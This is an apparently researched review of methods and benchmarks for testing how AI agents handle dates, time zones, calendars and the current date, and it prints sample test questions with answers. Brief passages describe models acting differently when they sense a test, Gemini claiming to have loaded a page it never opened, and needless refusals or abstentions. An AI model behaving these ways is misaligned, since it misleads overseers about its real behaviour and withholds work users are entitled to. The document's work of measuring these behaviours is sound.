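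For a calendar entry, the scorer should compare the instant, the time zone and the number of entries with what was expected. An agent that creates a meeting at the wrong hour and then adds a correct one leaves two meetings, and a search for the correct one would miss the mistake. If the entry will recur or is far in the future, the scorer also needs to check that the agent stored a zone name and not just an offset.

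Sometimes the agent should change nothing. If a user in New York asks for a reminder at 02:30 on 14 March 2027 and the rules require the agent to ask what the user meant, the calendar should still be empty when the agent replies. A crashed agent would also leave the calendar empty, so the scorer has to check that the agent asked the question as well.

An agent's score also depends on when its work is checked. The original Gaia2 ends a run at the agent's first message to the user. On tasks with a deadline, the agent that Jung and colleagues tested often sent a progress message before it had finished. All of those runs failed in the original environment, even when the agent would have completed the task on time. Jung and colleagues removed the first-message rule before comparing the environments.

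### Repeated and matched runs

The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task, two attempts on the same date will have different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). One pass on an ordinary date and one failure on a leap day are therefore weak evidence that the leap day caused the failure.

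Averages over many tasks also vary. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-5 passed 82.5% of tau2-bench's retail tasks, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The difference between two separate samples with that error would have a standard error of about 5.1 points, so a fall of less than ten points could easily be due to chance.

Matched runs reduce this problem. The tester gives the agent each task twice, once on an ordinary date and once on a boundary date, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two results. A task that is too hard for the agent on any date fails in both runs, so it adds no noise to the comparison. The order of the runs should be random, so that a slow server or a model update does not affect only the boundary runs. The agent must also start each run with an empty memory, or it may remember the task from the first run.

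### The McNemar test

To illustrate how to judge a result, suppose a tester gives an agent 200 matched tasks, and the agent passes 180 on ordinary dates and 160 on boundary dates.

| | Passes on the boundary date | Fails on the boundary date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the ordinary date | 154 | 26 | 180 |
| Fails on the ordinary date | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The McNemar test uses only the 32 tasks with different results in the two runs, because the 154 double passes and 14 double failures do not show which date was harder. If the date made no difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to fail on either date. The test therefore calculates how often 32 fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6.

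The chance of exactly *k* heads in 32 tosses is C(32, *k*) / 2³², where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 32. Adding the chances for *k* = 0 to 6, and doubling the total to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives:

*p* = 2 × 1,149,017 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0005

If the date had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 such experiments (*p* ≈ 0.0005). A standard test that ignored the matching and treated the results as two unrelated groups of 200 would give a *p* of about 0.005, ten times higher.

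The totals alone do not determine *p*. An agent could also pass 180 tasks on the ordinary date and 160 on the boundary date by failing 20 only on the ordinary date and 40 only on the boundary date. The difference would still be 20 tasks, but *p* would be about 0.01. Testers should therefore publish all four numbers in the table.

The best estimate of the effect is a fall of 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 15.4 points. That range is more informative than *p* for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because a small *p* does not mean a large effect.

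The coin-toss calculation is the exact form of the test. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* uses it when at most 50 pairs disagree and a quicker approximation otherwise. The paper does not adjust its significance levels for the number of comparisons. If a tester examines 20 kinds of boundary date and none has any effect, on average one will still have a *p* below 0.05. To guard against this, the tester can choose one main comparison in advance or require a smaller *p* for each.

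The test also assumes that the tasks are independent. If one faulty calendar tool caused all 26 boundary failures, the tester has found only one fault. Jung and colleagues compared two versions of a model over simulated working days. Tasks on the same day are related, so they used a paired test that treats each day as a group. An improvement of 7.6 percentage points gave a *p* of 0.039 in one comparison, but an improvement of 7.5 points gave 0.27 in another that covered twice as many days.

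If a tester runs each of 200 tasks five times on each of two dates, the results are not 1,000 independent pairs, because runs of the same task are related. The tester can first calculate the agent's pass rate for each task on each date and then compare the 200 pairs of rates.

### Dates that reveal the test

A model may notice that a date is false and behave differently. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. A system clock showing 2100 beside an email about a 2026 product launch is an obvious clue. The model might hide a fault by taking more care than usual, or it might question the date and never finish the task, which would look like a fault.

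A model is less likely to treat a date as implausible if it is in the near future. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2026 has no direct evidence that it isn't 2028. Comparing results for 29 February 2028 with those for 22 February 2028 helps control for any remaining effect, because the model should be about as likely to treat either date as implausible.

For dates much further away, the tester can often leave the clock alone and put the date in the task. For example, a task about a loan that ends in 2041 tests the 32-bit limit without setting the clock past 2038. This does not test how software behaves when the clock itself is past the limit, but the tester can check that separately, without a model.

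The tester should also search the agent's messages, and any reasoning it makes available, for remarks about being tested or about a strange date. If these remarks are more common on boundary dates, suspicion may explain part of the difference in results between those dates and ordinary ones. A lack of remarks doesn't rule this out, because the agent may notice something without mentioning it.

### What a boundary failure shows

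If an agent fails more often on boundary dates in well-matched runs, the date is probably the cause. The fault may lie in how the model handles dates, but it may also lie in a calendar tool, an old copy of the tz database or a prompt that omits the time zone.

To find which part caused a failure, the tester can repeat the failed tasks with one part changed. If the agent succeeds when the prompt contains the correct converted time, it had failed at the calculation. If the calendar tool gives the wrong result when the tester calls it directly with the right values, the model didn't cause the failure. The user misses the meeting in either case, so the failure still counts against the whole agent, but it should count against the model only when the tools and data were correct.

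Treating boundary-date tests as a measure of general reliability would require much more evidence. Princeton scores reliability separately from accuracy, based on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. A date-shift test mainly measures robustness, and only to one kind of disturbance.

An agent that scores well on one measure may not score well on another. One agent in Princeton's table completed 32.1% of the airline tasks and scored 0.76 for consistency, while another completed 78.5% and scored 0.72. The weaker agent was slightly more consistent, partly because failing the same tasks every time counts as consistency. Similarly, an agent with a good date library could score well on leap days but have poor judgement about everything else.

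Failures on boundary dates may reflect a general habit, such as acting on an assumption without checking it. If so, agents that fail on these dates should also do badly when unrelated assumptions break, such as when a disk is full or a tool returns incomplete data. Boundary scores should also predict those failures better than ordinary accuracy does. Otherwise, the link could just reflect that capable agents do better at everything.

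Testing this prediction requires many agents. Princeton's table has 13, so an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.82. Several agents built on the same model would add less information than the same number built on different models. The prediction should also hold for tasks not used to develop the test and, eventually, for failures in real use.

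## Testing date and time zone calculations

In the simplest test of how a model handles time, the question gives the date, the place and the rule, and the model works out the result. The answer doesn't depend on the present date, so the tester doesn't need a controlled clock and can easily run thousands of questions. CivilTime-Bench, which appeared in November 2026, is one such test.

### The questions and the five answer forms

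*When 1+1 ≠ 2* describes the benchmark's 11 types of question. Some involve clock changes, offsets that aren't whole hours, or travel across the International Date Line. Others ask for a business day, a week number, the start of a week, an interval, or a date described in words, such as "the Monday after next".

The questions come in two sets. The synthetic set contains 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions, which a program generated from templates. The natural set, HumanTime-500, contains 500 questions worded like everyday requests about scheduling, billing and deadlines. These are not real users' requests; GPT-5 Pro wrote them and three people checked them.

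Every answer must take one of five forms:

| Answer form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ABSTAIN` | No valid answer exists under the stated rule |
| `2026-03-29` or `2019-W01` | A date or a numbered week |
| `2026-03-29T02:15:00+01:00` | One instant, as local time with its offset |
| Two instants joined by a double bar | Both occurrences of a repeated local time |
| Two instants joined by two dots | An interval that includes its start but not its end |

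### Worked examples

The questions below follow the benchmark's patterns. In 2026, London's clocks went forward from 01:00 to 02:00 on 29 March and back from 02:00 to 01:00 on 25 October.

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped time | London, 29 March 2026, 00:45. Add 30 minutes. | 02:15, +01:00 |
| Repeated time, occurrence stated | London, 25 October 2026, the first 01:30. Add 45 minutes. | 01:15, +00:00 |
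| Repeated time, both wanted | Lord Howe Island, 5 April 2026, 01:45. Give every matching instant. | 01:45, +11:00 and 01:45, +10:30 |
| Date Line | Honolulu, 30 December 2025, 23:30. Add 90 minutes and convert to Kiritimati time. | 1 January 2026, 01:00, +14:00 |
| Offset with a fraction of an hour | London, 15 January 2026, 12:00. Convert to Kathmandu time. | 17:45, +05:45 |
| Interval | New York, 1 November 2026, from 00:30 for 165 minutes. | 00:30, −04:00 to 02:15, −05:00 |
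| Week number | Which ISO week contains 31 December 2018? | 2019-W01 |

A reliable method is to convert the starting time to UTC, add the minutes, and convert back. In the London question for March, 00:45 is also 00:45 UTC, and 30 minutes later it is 01:15 UTC. London has moved to UTC+01:00 by then, so its clocks show 02:15. In October, the first 01:30 is 00:30 UTC, and 45 minutes later it is 01:15 UTC. London has returned to UTC by then, so its clocks show 01:15, which is earlier than the 01:30 they showed at the start.

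Lord Howe's clocks go back half an hour, from 02:00 to 01:30, so the two instants are 30 minutes apart. A model that assumes a one-hour change will give the wrong offset for the later instant. In the Date Line question, 23:30 in Honolulu is 09:30 UTC on 31 December. Ninety minutes later, it is 11:00 UTC and already New Year's Day in Kiritimati, which is 14 hours ahead of UTC. The New York interval lasts 2 hours 45 minutes, although the clock readings are 1 hour 45 minutes apart.

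Under ISO 8601, the international date standard, numbered weeks start on Monday and belong to the year that contains their Thursday. Monday 31 December 2018 therefore belongs to ISO year 2019, because the Thursday of that week was 3 January 2019.

If the starting time does not exist, the question must include a rule for handling it. Suppose a user asks what time it will be 30 minutes after 01:30 on 29 March 2026 in London. If the rule is to reject impossible times, the answer is ABSTAIN. If the rule moves the start to the first valid time, 02:00, the answer is 02:30. If it moves the start forward by the length of the gap, to 02:30, the answer is 03:00.

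The business-day questions also depend on a rule. The program that generates them skips weekends but not public holidays, so the fifth business day after Friday 18 December 2026 is Friday 25 December. A model that skipped Christmas Day and answered Monday 28 December would be marked wrong, even though most users in New York would prefer its answer. Testers who copy this design should state in the question which days count.

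### Separating format from correctness

CivilTime-Bench scores each reply in three ways. ContractOK records whether the raw reply follows the required form exactly, with no added text. FormatOK records whether the answer has a valid form after a program extracts it from the reply and tidies it. Exact match, the main score, records whether the tidied answer equals the reference answer, with no partial credit.

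For the London question in October, a model might reply "The call ends at 2026-10-25T01:15+00:00." This fails ContractOK because of the extra words and missing seconds, but it passes FormatOK and exact match. A reply of only `2026-10-25T02:15:00+00:00` passes ContractOK and FormatOK but fails exact match because it is an hour late.

The extraction program can also cause errors because, according to the paper's pseudocode, it accepts the first valid answer it finds. A reply that repeats the starting time before giving the result could therefore lose credit for a correct calculation. The researchers also limited replies to 128 tokens (word fragments) where the model allowed a limit, which left little room for step-by-step working.

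### Results on the natural questions

The researchers tested each model with a minimal prompt and with one that explained the answer forms and conventions. The table gives percentages for the 500 natural questions.

| Model | Correct, minimal prompt | Correct, forms explained | Valid form, minimal prompt | Valid form, forms explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
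| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 29.4 | 64.2 |

A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero with the minimal prompt because it repeated the prompt instead of answering. It is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, so this score does not measure its ability with dates.

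Phi-4 scored much higher when the prompt explained the answer formats, because more of its answers were in a format the scorer could read. There was no sign that it calculated better, as the share of its valid answers that were correct fell from 52% to 45%. Gemma's score also rose, and the correct share of its valid answers increased from 21% to 30%. These shares are only a rough guide, because the questions that a model answers in a valid format may also be the easier ones.

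Worked examples in the prompt helped some models much more than instructions did. With eight examples, Qwen's score rose to 51.8%. But the examples were always of the same type as the question, and an agent's developer cannot know in advance which type a user will ask.

All seven models are small or old by the standards of December 2026. Five are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two are low-cost models from 2025. The scores show that the test can distinguish between models, but not how often a leading model of late 2026 would fail.

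### Results by type of question

The paper's most detailed breakdown covers Gemma, Mistral and Qwen on the synthetic questions, with the answer forms explained. All three models answered at most 1.9% of Date Line questions and at most 3.0% of business-day questions correctly. Gemma did best on skipped times, at 55.0%, and on offset arithmetic, at 44.3%. Gemma and Mistral answered no week-number questions correctly, while Qwen reached 13.6%.

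Mistral's 69.0% on ambiguous times is poor evidence that it can recognize a repeated time, because this is the question type with the duplicated reference answers. About 782 of its answers were scored as correct, but only 170 questions have any other kind of reference answer, so at least 612 of those answers matched a faulty label.

GPT-5-nano had low error rates on several question types but did poorly on skipped times in the natural set. That set has only 25 to 60 questions of each type. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 63%, so small differences between types may be due to chance.

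The paper's error analysis lists five common mistakes, without counting them:

- rounding or misapplying an offset such as Kathmandu's +05:45
- choosing the wrong occurrence of a repeated time
- moving the date the wrong way across the Date Line
- mishandling weekends when counting business days
- assigning a week to the wrong year around 1 January

A tester can use this list to write follow-up questions. For example, if a model converts noon in London to 18:00 in Kathmandu, the tester can ask for the offset alone to find out whether the model got it wrong or rounded the result.

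### Training on the test's own patterns

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples of a task, produced the highest scores on the synthetic set. The four open models with usable results scored 74.6% to 86.6%. The three that also had valid results on the natural questions scored only 36.6% to 45.2% on them.

The natural questions do not seem much harder than the synthetic ones. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5-nano scored 76.9% on a sample of the synthetic questions and 73.2% on the natural ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.3% and 57.8%. More likely, the open models learned the templates from fine-tuning better than they learned the calendar. After fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored 36.6% on the natural questions, well below the 45.0% it scored when it was instead given a prompt explaining the answer forms.

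A difference in answer format may account for a small part of the drop. For questions about ISO weeks, the correct answer is a week label such as 2019-W01 in the synthetic set but a date in the natural set. This affects at most 25 of the 500 natural questions, so it can explain at most five percentage points of drops that ranged from 36 to 47 points. A developer who reports a high score on generated questions should therefore also test the model on questions that someone else wrote.

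### Converting between calendars

CivilTime-Bench uses only the Gregorian calendar. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2026) tests conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date some days or weeks later in another. For example, if today is 1 July 2025, the Hebrew date ten days later is 15 Tammuz 5785. Other questions ask when a festival falls in a different year.

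Each question template has matching code that calculates the reference answer, so testers can generate new questions for any date. The researchers used 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, with 1,780 questions for each date and 37,380 in all. Six models averaged 34.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 did best with 50.6%. Accuracy fell sharply for future dates.

The average overstates the models' ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question is "Yes". A program that always printed "Yes" would score 100% on those questions. On questions that required a date, the six models averaged about 25%.

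Miao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a function that converts dates between the calendars and had it write and run code. This "Time Agent" scored 95.31%, while GPT-4o alone scored 43.01%. Web search raised GPT-4o's score only to 43.69%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 59.29% without the function.

The Time Agent's result shows that GPT-4o could write short programs that called a suitable function. But the same function had also produced the reference answers, so any error in it would have gone unnoticed. The agent also didn't have to find the function or choose between versions of a calendar. The Islamic calendar has several versions, which can start a month on different days, and a user in Saudi Arabia may need a different version from the one in a Python library.

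The models in SPAN date from 2024 and early 2025. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar* (2025), a study of the Japanese calendar, found that the leading models then could do basic conversions, but most models struggled with harder tasks. A low average across several calendars can therefore hide good performance on simple conversions in one of them.

### Combining time and place

People usually name a city and leave the time zone to the listener. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, tested whether models can fill in that step. Their dataset, GeoTemp, covers 289 cities in 217 countries, with 332,928 prompts of four kinds. Every prompt starts with the date and time in one city. The question then asks for:

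- the same time again
- the time there in a few hours
- the current time in another city
- the time in another city in a few hours

The best of the eight open models, Llama 3 70B, got almost everything right when the question involved one city. It scored 56.1% when it had to find the current time in another city and 33.4% when it also had to add hours. (The paper's introduction gives 25.4% for the hardest task, but the detailed results give 33.4%.)

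The researchers then asked Llama 3 70B for each city's offset directly, and it got 90.0% right. If errors for two cities were independent, it would give both offsets correctly for about 81% of pairs, far above its 33.4% on the hardest task, so missing knowledge of the offsets cannot explain most of the failures. When the prompt included both time zones, the model's score rose to 76.3%, and most of the improvement came from cities whose offsets it had given correctly when asked directly.

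One researcher also classified 200 of the model's wrong answers on that task. In 48.2%, the model used a wrong offset for at least one city, and in 25.3% it mishandled daylight saving time. In another 22.3%, it had the right offsets but miscalculated the difference between them.

An agent may give the right time zone for Phoenix when asked, then use the wrong one when booking a meeting. Testers therefore need to check which time zone the agent uses while doing the task.

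### Dates in ten languages

The Temporal Reasoning Dataset tests basic operations that a voice assistant might need. Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues built it at Amazon from question templates that native speakers and language experts wrote or reviewed in ten languages (*Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). Its 104,000 questions cover five groups of tasks: adding and subtracting time, durations, repeating events, weeks, and days of the week.

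The strongest models, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, added days to a date correctly every time in all ten languages at the medium difficulty level. Repeating events were much harder. The two models scored 82% and 66% in English, and most of the weaker models scored below 25%. Since the models could add days, the difficulty was probably in working out how many to add.

Scores on weekday and week-boundary questions fell for dates after about 2050, while scores on duration questions stayed steady up to 2095. Mazzia and colleagues infer that the models had memorized which weekday belongs to which date instead of calculating it. The models were told to give only the answer, so the test is little evidence of how well a model does when it can reason step by step.

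One surprising result in the paper is probably a table error. The summary gives Claude 3.5 Haiku 98% on weekdays and weeks in Hindi but only 38% in English, and the researchers suggest that its training data may explain the gap. The detailed results give the model 100% on English weekdays and 85% on English weeks, an average of 92.5%. The 38% matches the average for another model, Command R Plus. Anyone using a benchmark to choose a model for one language should check the detailed results before relying on the summary.

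The date format in a question can also affect the result. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote each question in four date formats and five languages. In languages with little training data and in rarer calendar formats, models often split dates into fragments that didn't match the year, month and day, and accuracy fell sharply. The English questions include dates such as 03/07/2023 for 3 July, which an American reader would take as 7 March. A tester who wants to measure only arithmetic should write dates as year-month-day and test other formats separately.

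### Why running code is only part of the answer

One objection to all these tests is that an agent can call a date library, which correctly handles leap years such as 2028, instead of calculating dates itself. The Time Agent's jump from 43% to 95% supports this objection, and a developer whose agent still does date arithmetic without tools should give it a date library first.

ClockBench tests whether models can read pictures of clocks. The Decoder reported that when models read the time correctly, they almost always got the later calculations and time zone conversions right. The hard part was reading the clock, which a date library cannot do for the agent.

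Wang and Dong (2026) give clearer evidence in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*. They gave models several clues and asked for every date that fit them all. A puzzle in this style might ask for every Friday the 13th in the year of the first crewed Moon landing. The model has to recall or look up the year, 1969, and then search the calendar for the only match, 13 June.

GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the 600 puzzles without tools and 84.7% when Wang and Dong replaced the events with explicit dates. Web search helped, but a code interpreter lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles, with or without search. GPT-4.1 gained from the interpreter when it could also search. Wang and Dong used standard tools without tuning them, so a better-designed agent might do well. Still, their results show that adding code does not always help when the hard part is finding the inputs.

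Even simple arithmetic can go wrong in code. This Python program tries to answer the London question for October:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

london = ZoneInfo("Europe/London")
start = datetime(2026, 10, 25, 1, 30, tzinfo=london)
print(start + timedelta(minutes=45))
# 2026-10-25 02:15:00+00:00
```

The correct answer is 01:15. Python interprets 01:30 as its first occurrence, as the question requires. But it ignores the change of offset when adding, just as it does when subtracting, so its result is an hour late. An agent can avoid this error by converting to UTC before adding, if the model identifies the need to.

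### Testing each choice separately

Code can do the arithmetic reliably once the agent has made four choices: whether to use a tool, which time zone applies, how to handle an irregular time, and which version of the rules to use. The table shows how to test each choice while keeping the others fixed.

| Choice | What the tester supplies | What the tester varies | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|---|
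| Use of a tool | The zone and the rule | The difficulty, and whether tools are available | Whether the agent calls a tool |
| Time zone | A working calculator and the rule | A city alone, or a city with its zone name | The zone that the agent sends to the tool |
| Irregular times | The zone and a calculator | The stated rule, or no rule | The answer, or a question to the user |
| Rule version | The zone, the rule and a calculator | The tz database release behind the tool | Whether the answer changes with the release |

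*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes DateTimeEnv, a set of tasks suitable for testing tool use. It provides tools for adding days, counting the days between two dates and finding a weekday. Easy questions stay within one month, medium ones cross a month boundary or a leap day, and hard ones require finding the weekday of an arbitrary date or calculating over several years.

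A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, got every English weekday question right at the medium level of Amazon's test. The tester should therefore run each question several times without tools to learn whether the model needs them. Skipping a tool call is a fault only if the model often gets the question wrong without the tool.

The need for a tool also depends on the prompt. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time* (2026) found that agents called a clock tool in 93.5% of replies when the prompt omitted the date and in 17.9% when it included the date.

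To test whether an agent picks the right time zone, the tester should include some cities where the obvious zone is wrong, such as Phoenix or Coyhaique. A request can also name an ambiguous city, such as Portland, which could be in Oregon or in Maine, three hours ahead. The tester can check the tool's log to see which zone the agent used, then repeat the task with the zone name supplied to see how many failures came from choosing the wrong zone.

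**Irregular times.** The tester can ask about one impossible time under several rules, as in the London example with three possible answers, and then ask again without giving a rule. The agent should then ask the user which rule to use or explain the assumption it made. Even if a strict tool such as *ev-flow* returns an error, the agent still has to decide what to do next.

An agent can also refuse too often, so CivilTime-Bench measures both how often a model abstains on impossible questions and how often it abstains on answerable ones. If 10 of 100 questions have no valid answer, an agent that never abstains can still score 90% overall, while one that always abstains catches all 10 but answers none of the other 90.

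A third measure, F1, combines correct, needless and missed abstentions. If an agent abstains correctly on 8 of the 10 impossible questions and needlessly on 9 of the other 90, its F1 is 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 9 + 2), or about 59%. The benchmark does not count an empty or unreadable reply as an abstention.

To test which version of the time zone rules an agent uses, the tester can run the same task with two releases of the tz database. For example, a 09:00 meeting in Calgary on 11 January 2027 should convert to 16:00 UTC with an earlier release and 15:00 UTC with release 2026c. If the agent gives the same answer in both runs, it is probably relying on the model's memory instead of the tool.

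In another run, the tester can keep the old release and add an email about Alberta's new rules to the agent's inbox. A careful agent would notice the conflict and mention it before booking. The tester should score whether it does so separately from the conversion, because trusting an outdated tool is a different mistake from miscalculating.

After testing the four choices separately, the tester should also run complete tasks in which the agent makes all of them itself. If an agent gets each choice right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in about 81% of tasks.

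## Testing whether an agent knows today's date

The questions in CivilTime-Bench include the date, but an agent doing ordinary work often has to find it. If an agent wrongly uses 2024 as the current year, it will search the wrong dates for a request such as "find me a hotel for next weekend". Even an agent with the right date can give an answer that was true when its training data ended but is now out of date.

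### Why models place the present too early

A model that isn't given the current date can only estimate it from training data, which ends months before the model's release. Suppose the data ends in January 2026, the developer releases the model in July 2026, and customers use it until July 2027. If the model treats the end of its data as the present, its date will be six months behind at release and 18 months behind by July 2027.

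Training data also covers the final months before the cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about events for years. The public training data for the OLMo 2 models runs to December 2023, but the year mentioned most often was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find the year that models treat as the present. The first gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compares the probabilities of "was", "is" and "will" as the next word. If "was" is more likely than the other two, the model treats 2019 as past. The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely counts as the model's present. Across 13 base models, which have had no instruction training, that year differed from the end of the training data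 by 0.85 years on average.

The second test is to ask the model for the current year. Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers changed with the wording of the question, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every four-digit number in the instruction examples, the model answered 2223. The year a model gives therefore depends heavily on a late stage of its training and is a poor guide to how recent its knowledge is.

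A model can guess the date more accurately by allowing for the delay between training and use. If the last events it knows well are from early 2026, the present is probably late 2026 or 2027. Testers can give credit for this reasoning when the model has no way to look up the date.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state one knowledge cutoff for a model, but its knowledge of different subjects can end at different times. *Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date when a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. In its example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, but the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

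One cause is that many developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newest collections contain a lot of old text. Another is that software for removing duplicates can miss slightly different copies of a page, so several old versions may outweigh the latest one.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' cutoffs from 1,713 questions, about seven a week, on news events between 2021 and 2025. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates after which a model's scores dropped.

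| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops in the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The early drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may partly reflect caution. Between its two drops, the model refused 46.8% of the questions, and a refusal scores badly even when the model could have answered correctly.

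Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before its scores dropped. Early versions of ChatGPT had a September 2021 cutoff, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up that date from text about them.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also found that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is a more reliable limit, provided that the developer doesn't later update the model or add newer information to its system prompt. Testers who want a fact that the model can't know without searching should therefore choose one that changed after the model's release.

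### Four failures to test separately

A wrong answer about the present can come from any of four failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Example in December 2026 | Test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the wrong year | The agent dates a letter 2024 | Remove every date and set a task that needs one | The agent uses a year without checking or stating its assumption |
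| Rejecting a correct date | The agent calls 2026 "hypothetical" | Supply the real date and a task that depends on it | The agent disputes the date or works from another |
| Searching with an outdated year | The agent searches for "visa rules 2024" | Supply the date and ask for current information | The search log contains the wrong year |
| Stating an old fact as current | The agent names a former chief executive | Ask about something that changed after the model's release | The agent gives the old answer without a warning |

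The test should include both direct questions, such as "What year is it?", and questions that depend on the date, such as how old someone born in March 1990 is. A model may reply to the first kind that it cannot know, then silently assume a year when answering the second. If the agent has a clock tool, testers can check the log to see whether it called the tool before using a date.

### Models that disputed the true date

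In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, and it accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it had access to live information. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reaction, "a massive case of temporal shock".

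Users of Google's developer forum had described similar conversations with Gemini 2.5 that spring. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told the model that it was 29 March 2025, and the model treated this as a hypothetical future. The model said it had opened a time website that showed the date as May 2024. Testers should check such a claim against the tool log, because a model can report opening a page it never loaded.

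In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user questioned this, it apologized and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. A scorer who looked only for an apology would have recorded a recovery, although the model was still treating 2024 as the current year.

Doubts about the date can also affect tasks that have little to do with dates. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a request for Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning treated the text as fiction set in 2025. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent offered to add references to a user's website, but the links it supplied did not work. The agent explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future.

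All five cases involve Gemini models, but three come from Google's own forum, so they don't show that other companies' models do this less often. Each case is also a single conversation, and a tester would need repeated runs to estimate how often it happens.

This test should use the real date, because an agent that doubts a clock the tester has set to 2028 is right to do so. The test also needs some dates that an agent should reject, because otherwise an agent that accepts every date would get full marks. One realistic example is 1 January 1970, the Unix epoch, which a clock can show when a device loses its stored time. The agent should then look for another source or ask the user.

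### Searching in the wrong year

An agent that wrongly treats 2024 as the current year may add "2024" to a search query. The search engine then favours old pages, and their dates appear to confirm the mistake. There does not seem to be a published count of how often this happens, but testers can measure it from search logs. The stored pages should include good matches for both the wrong year and the current one, so that a wrong year in the query visibly changes the results. Some tasks do need an earlier year, such as a question asked in 2026 about a 2025 tax return, and the scorer has to allow for these.

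The closest published evidence comes from agents whose search tools were restricted by date. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs. In one experiment, they cut off Google results three years before each paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. The cutoff affected the agents' performance, but less so for agents with more capable models.

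In a second experiment, the agent chose among several search tools that each covered one year. By default it chose the most recent year. When the researchers told it to reason step by step about which information was relevant, it tried more years. The table shows how similar in meaning the agent's version was to the real abstract, from 0 to 1, when half the words were missing.

| Model and year of the papers | Ordinary instructions | Step-by-step instructions |
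|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, 2003 | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4-turbo, 2015 | 0.783 | 0.859 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2003 | 0.732 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2015 | 0.794 | 0.607 |

The same instruction helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one. The models may have seen these well-known abstracts in training, which would hide some of the effect of bad search results. Because the abstracts do not change, the experiment could not show whether an agent would notice that a search result was out of date.

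### Old facts and EvolveBench

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change, such as who leads a country or which team an athlete plays for. It has ten tasks and treats 31 December 2024 as the present. Two of the tasks add a paragraph from the wrong time. One pairs a question about the past with the current fact, and the other pairs a question about the present with an old fact, such as an outdated search result might give.

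The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the misleading paragraph.

| Model | Past question, no paragraph | Past question, newer paragraph | Present question, no paragraph | Present question, older paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
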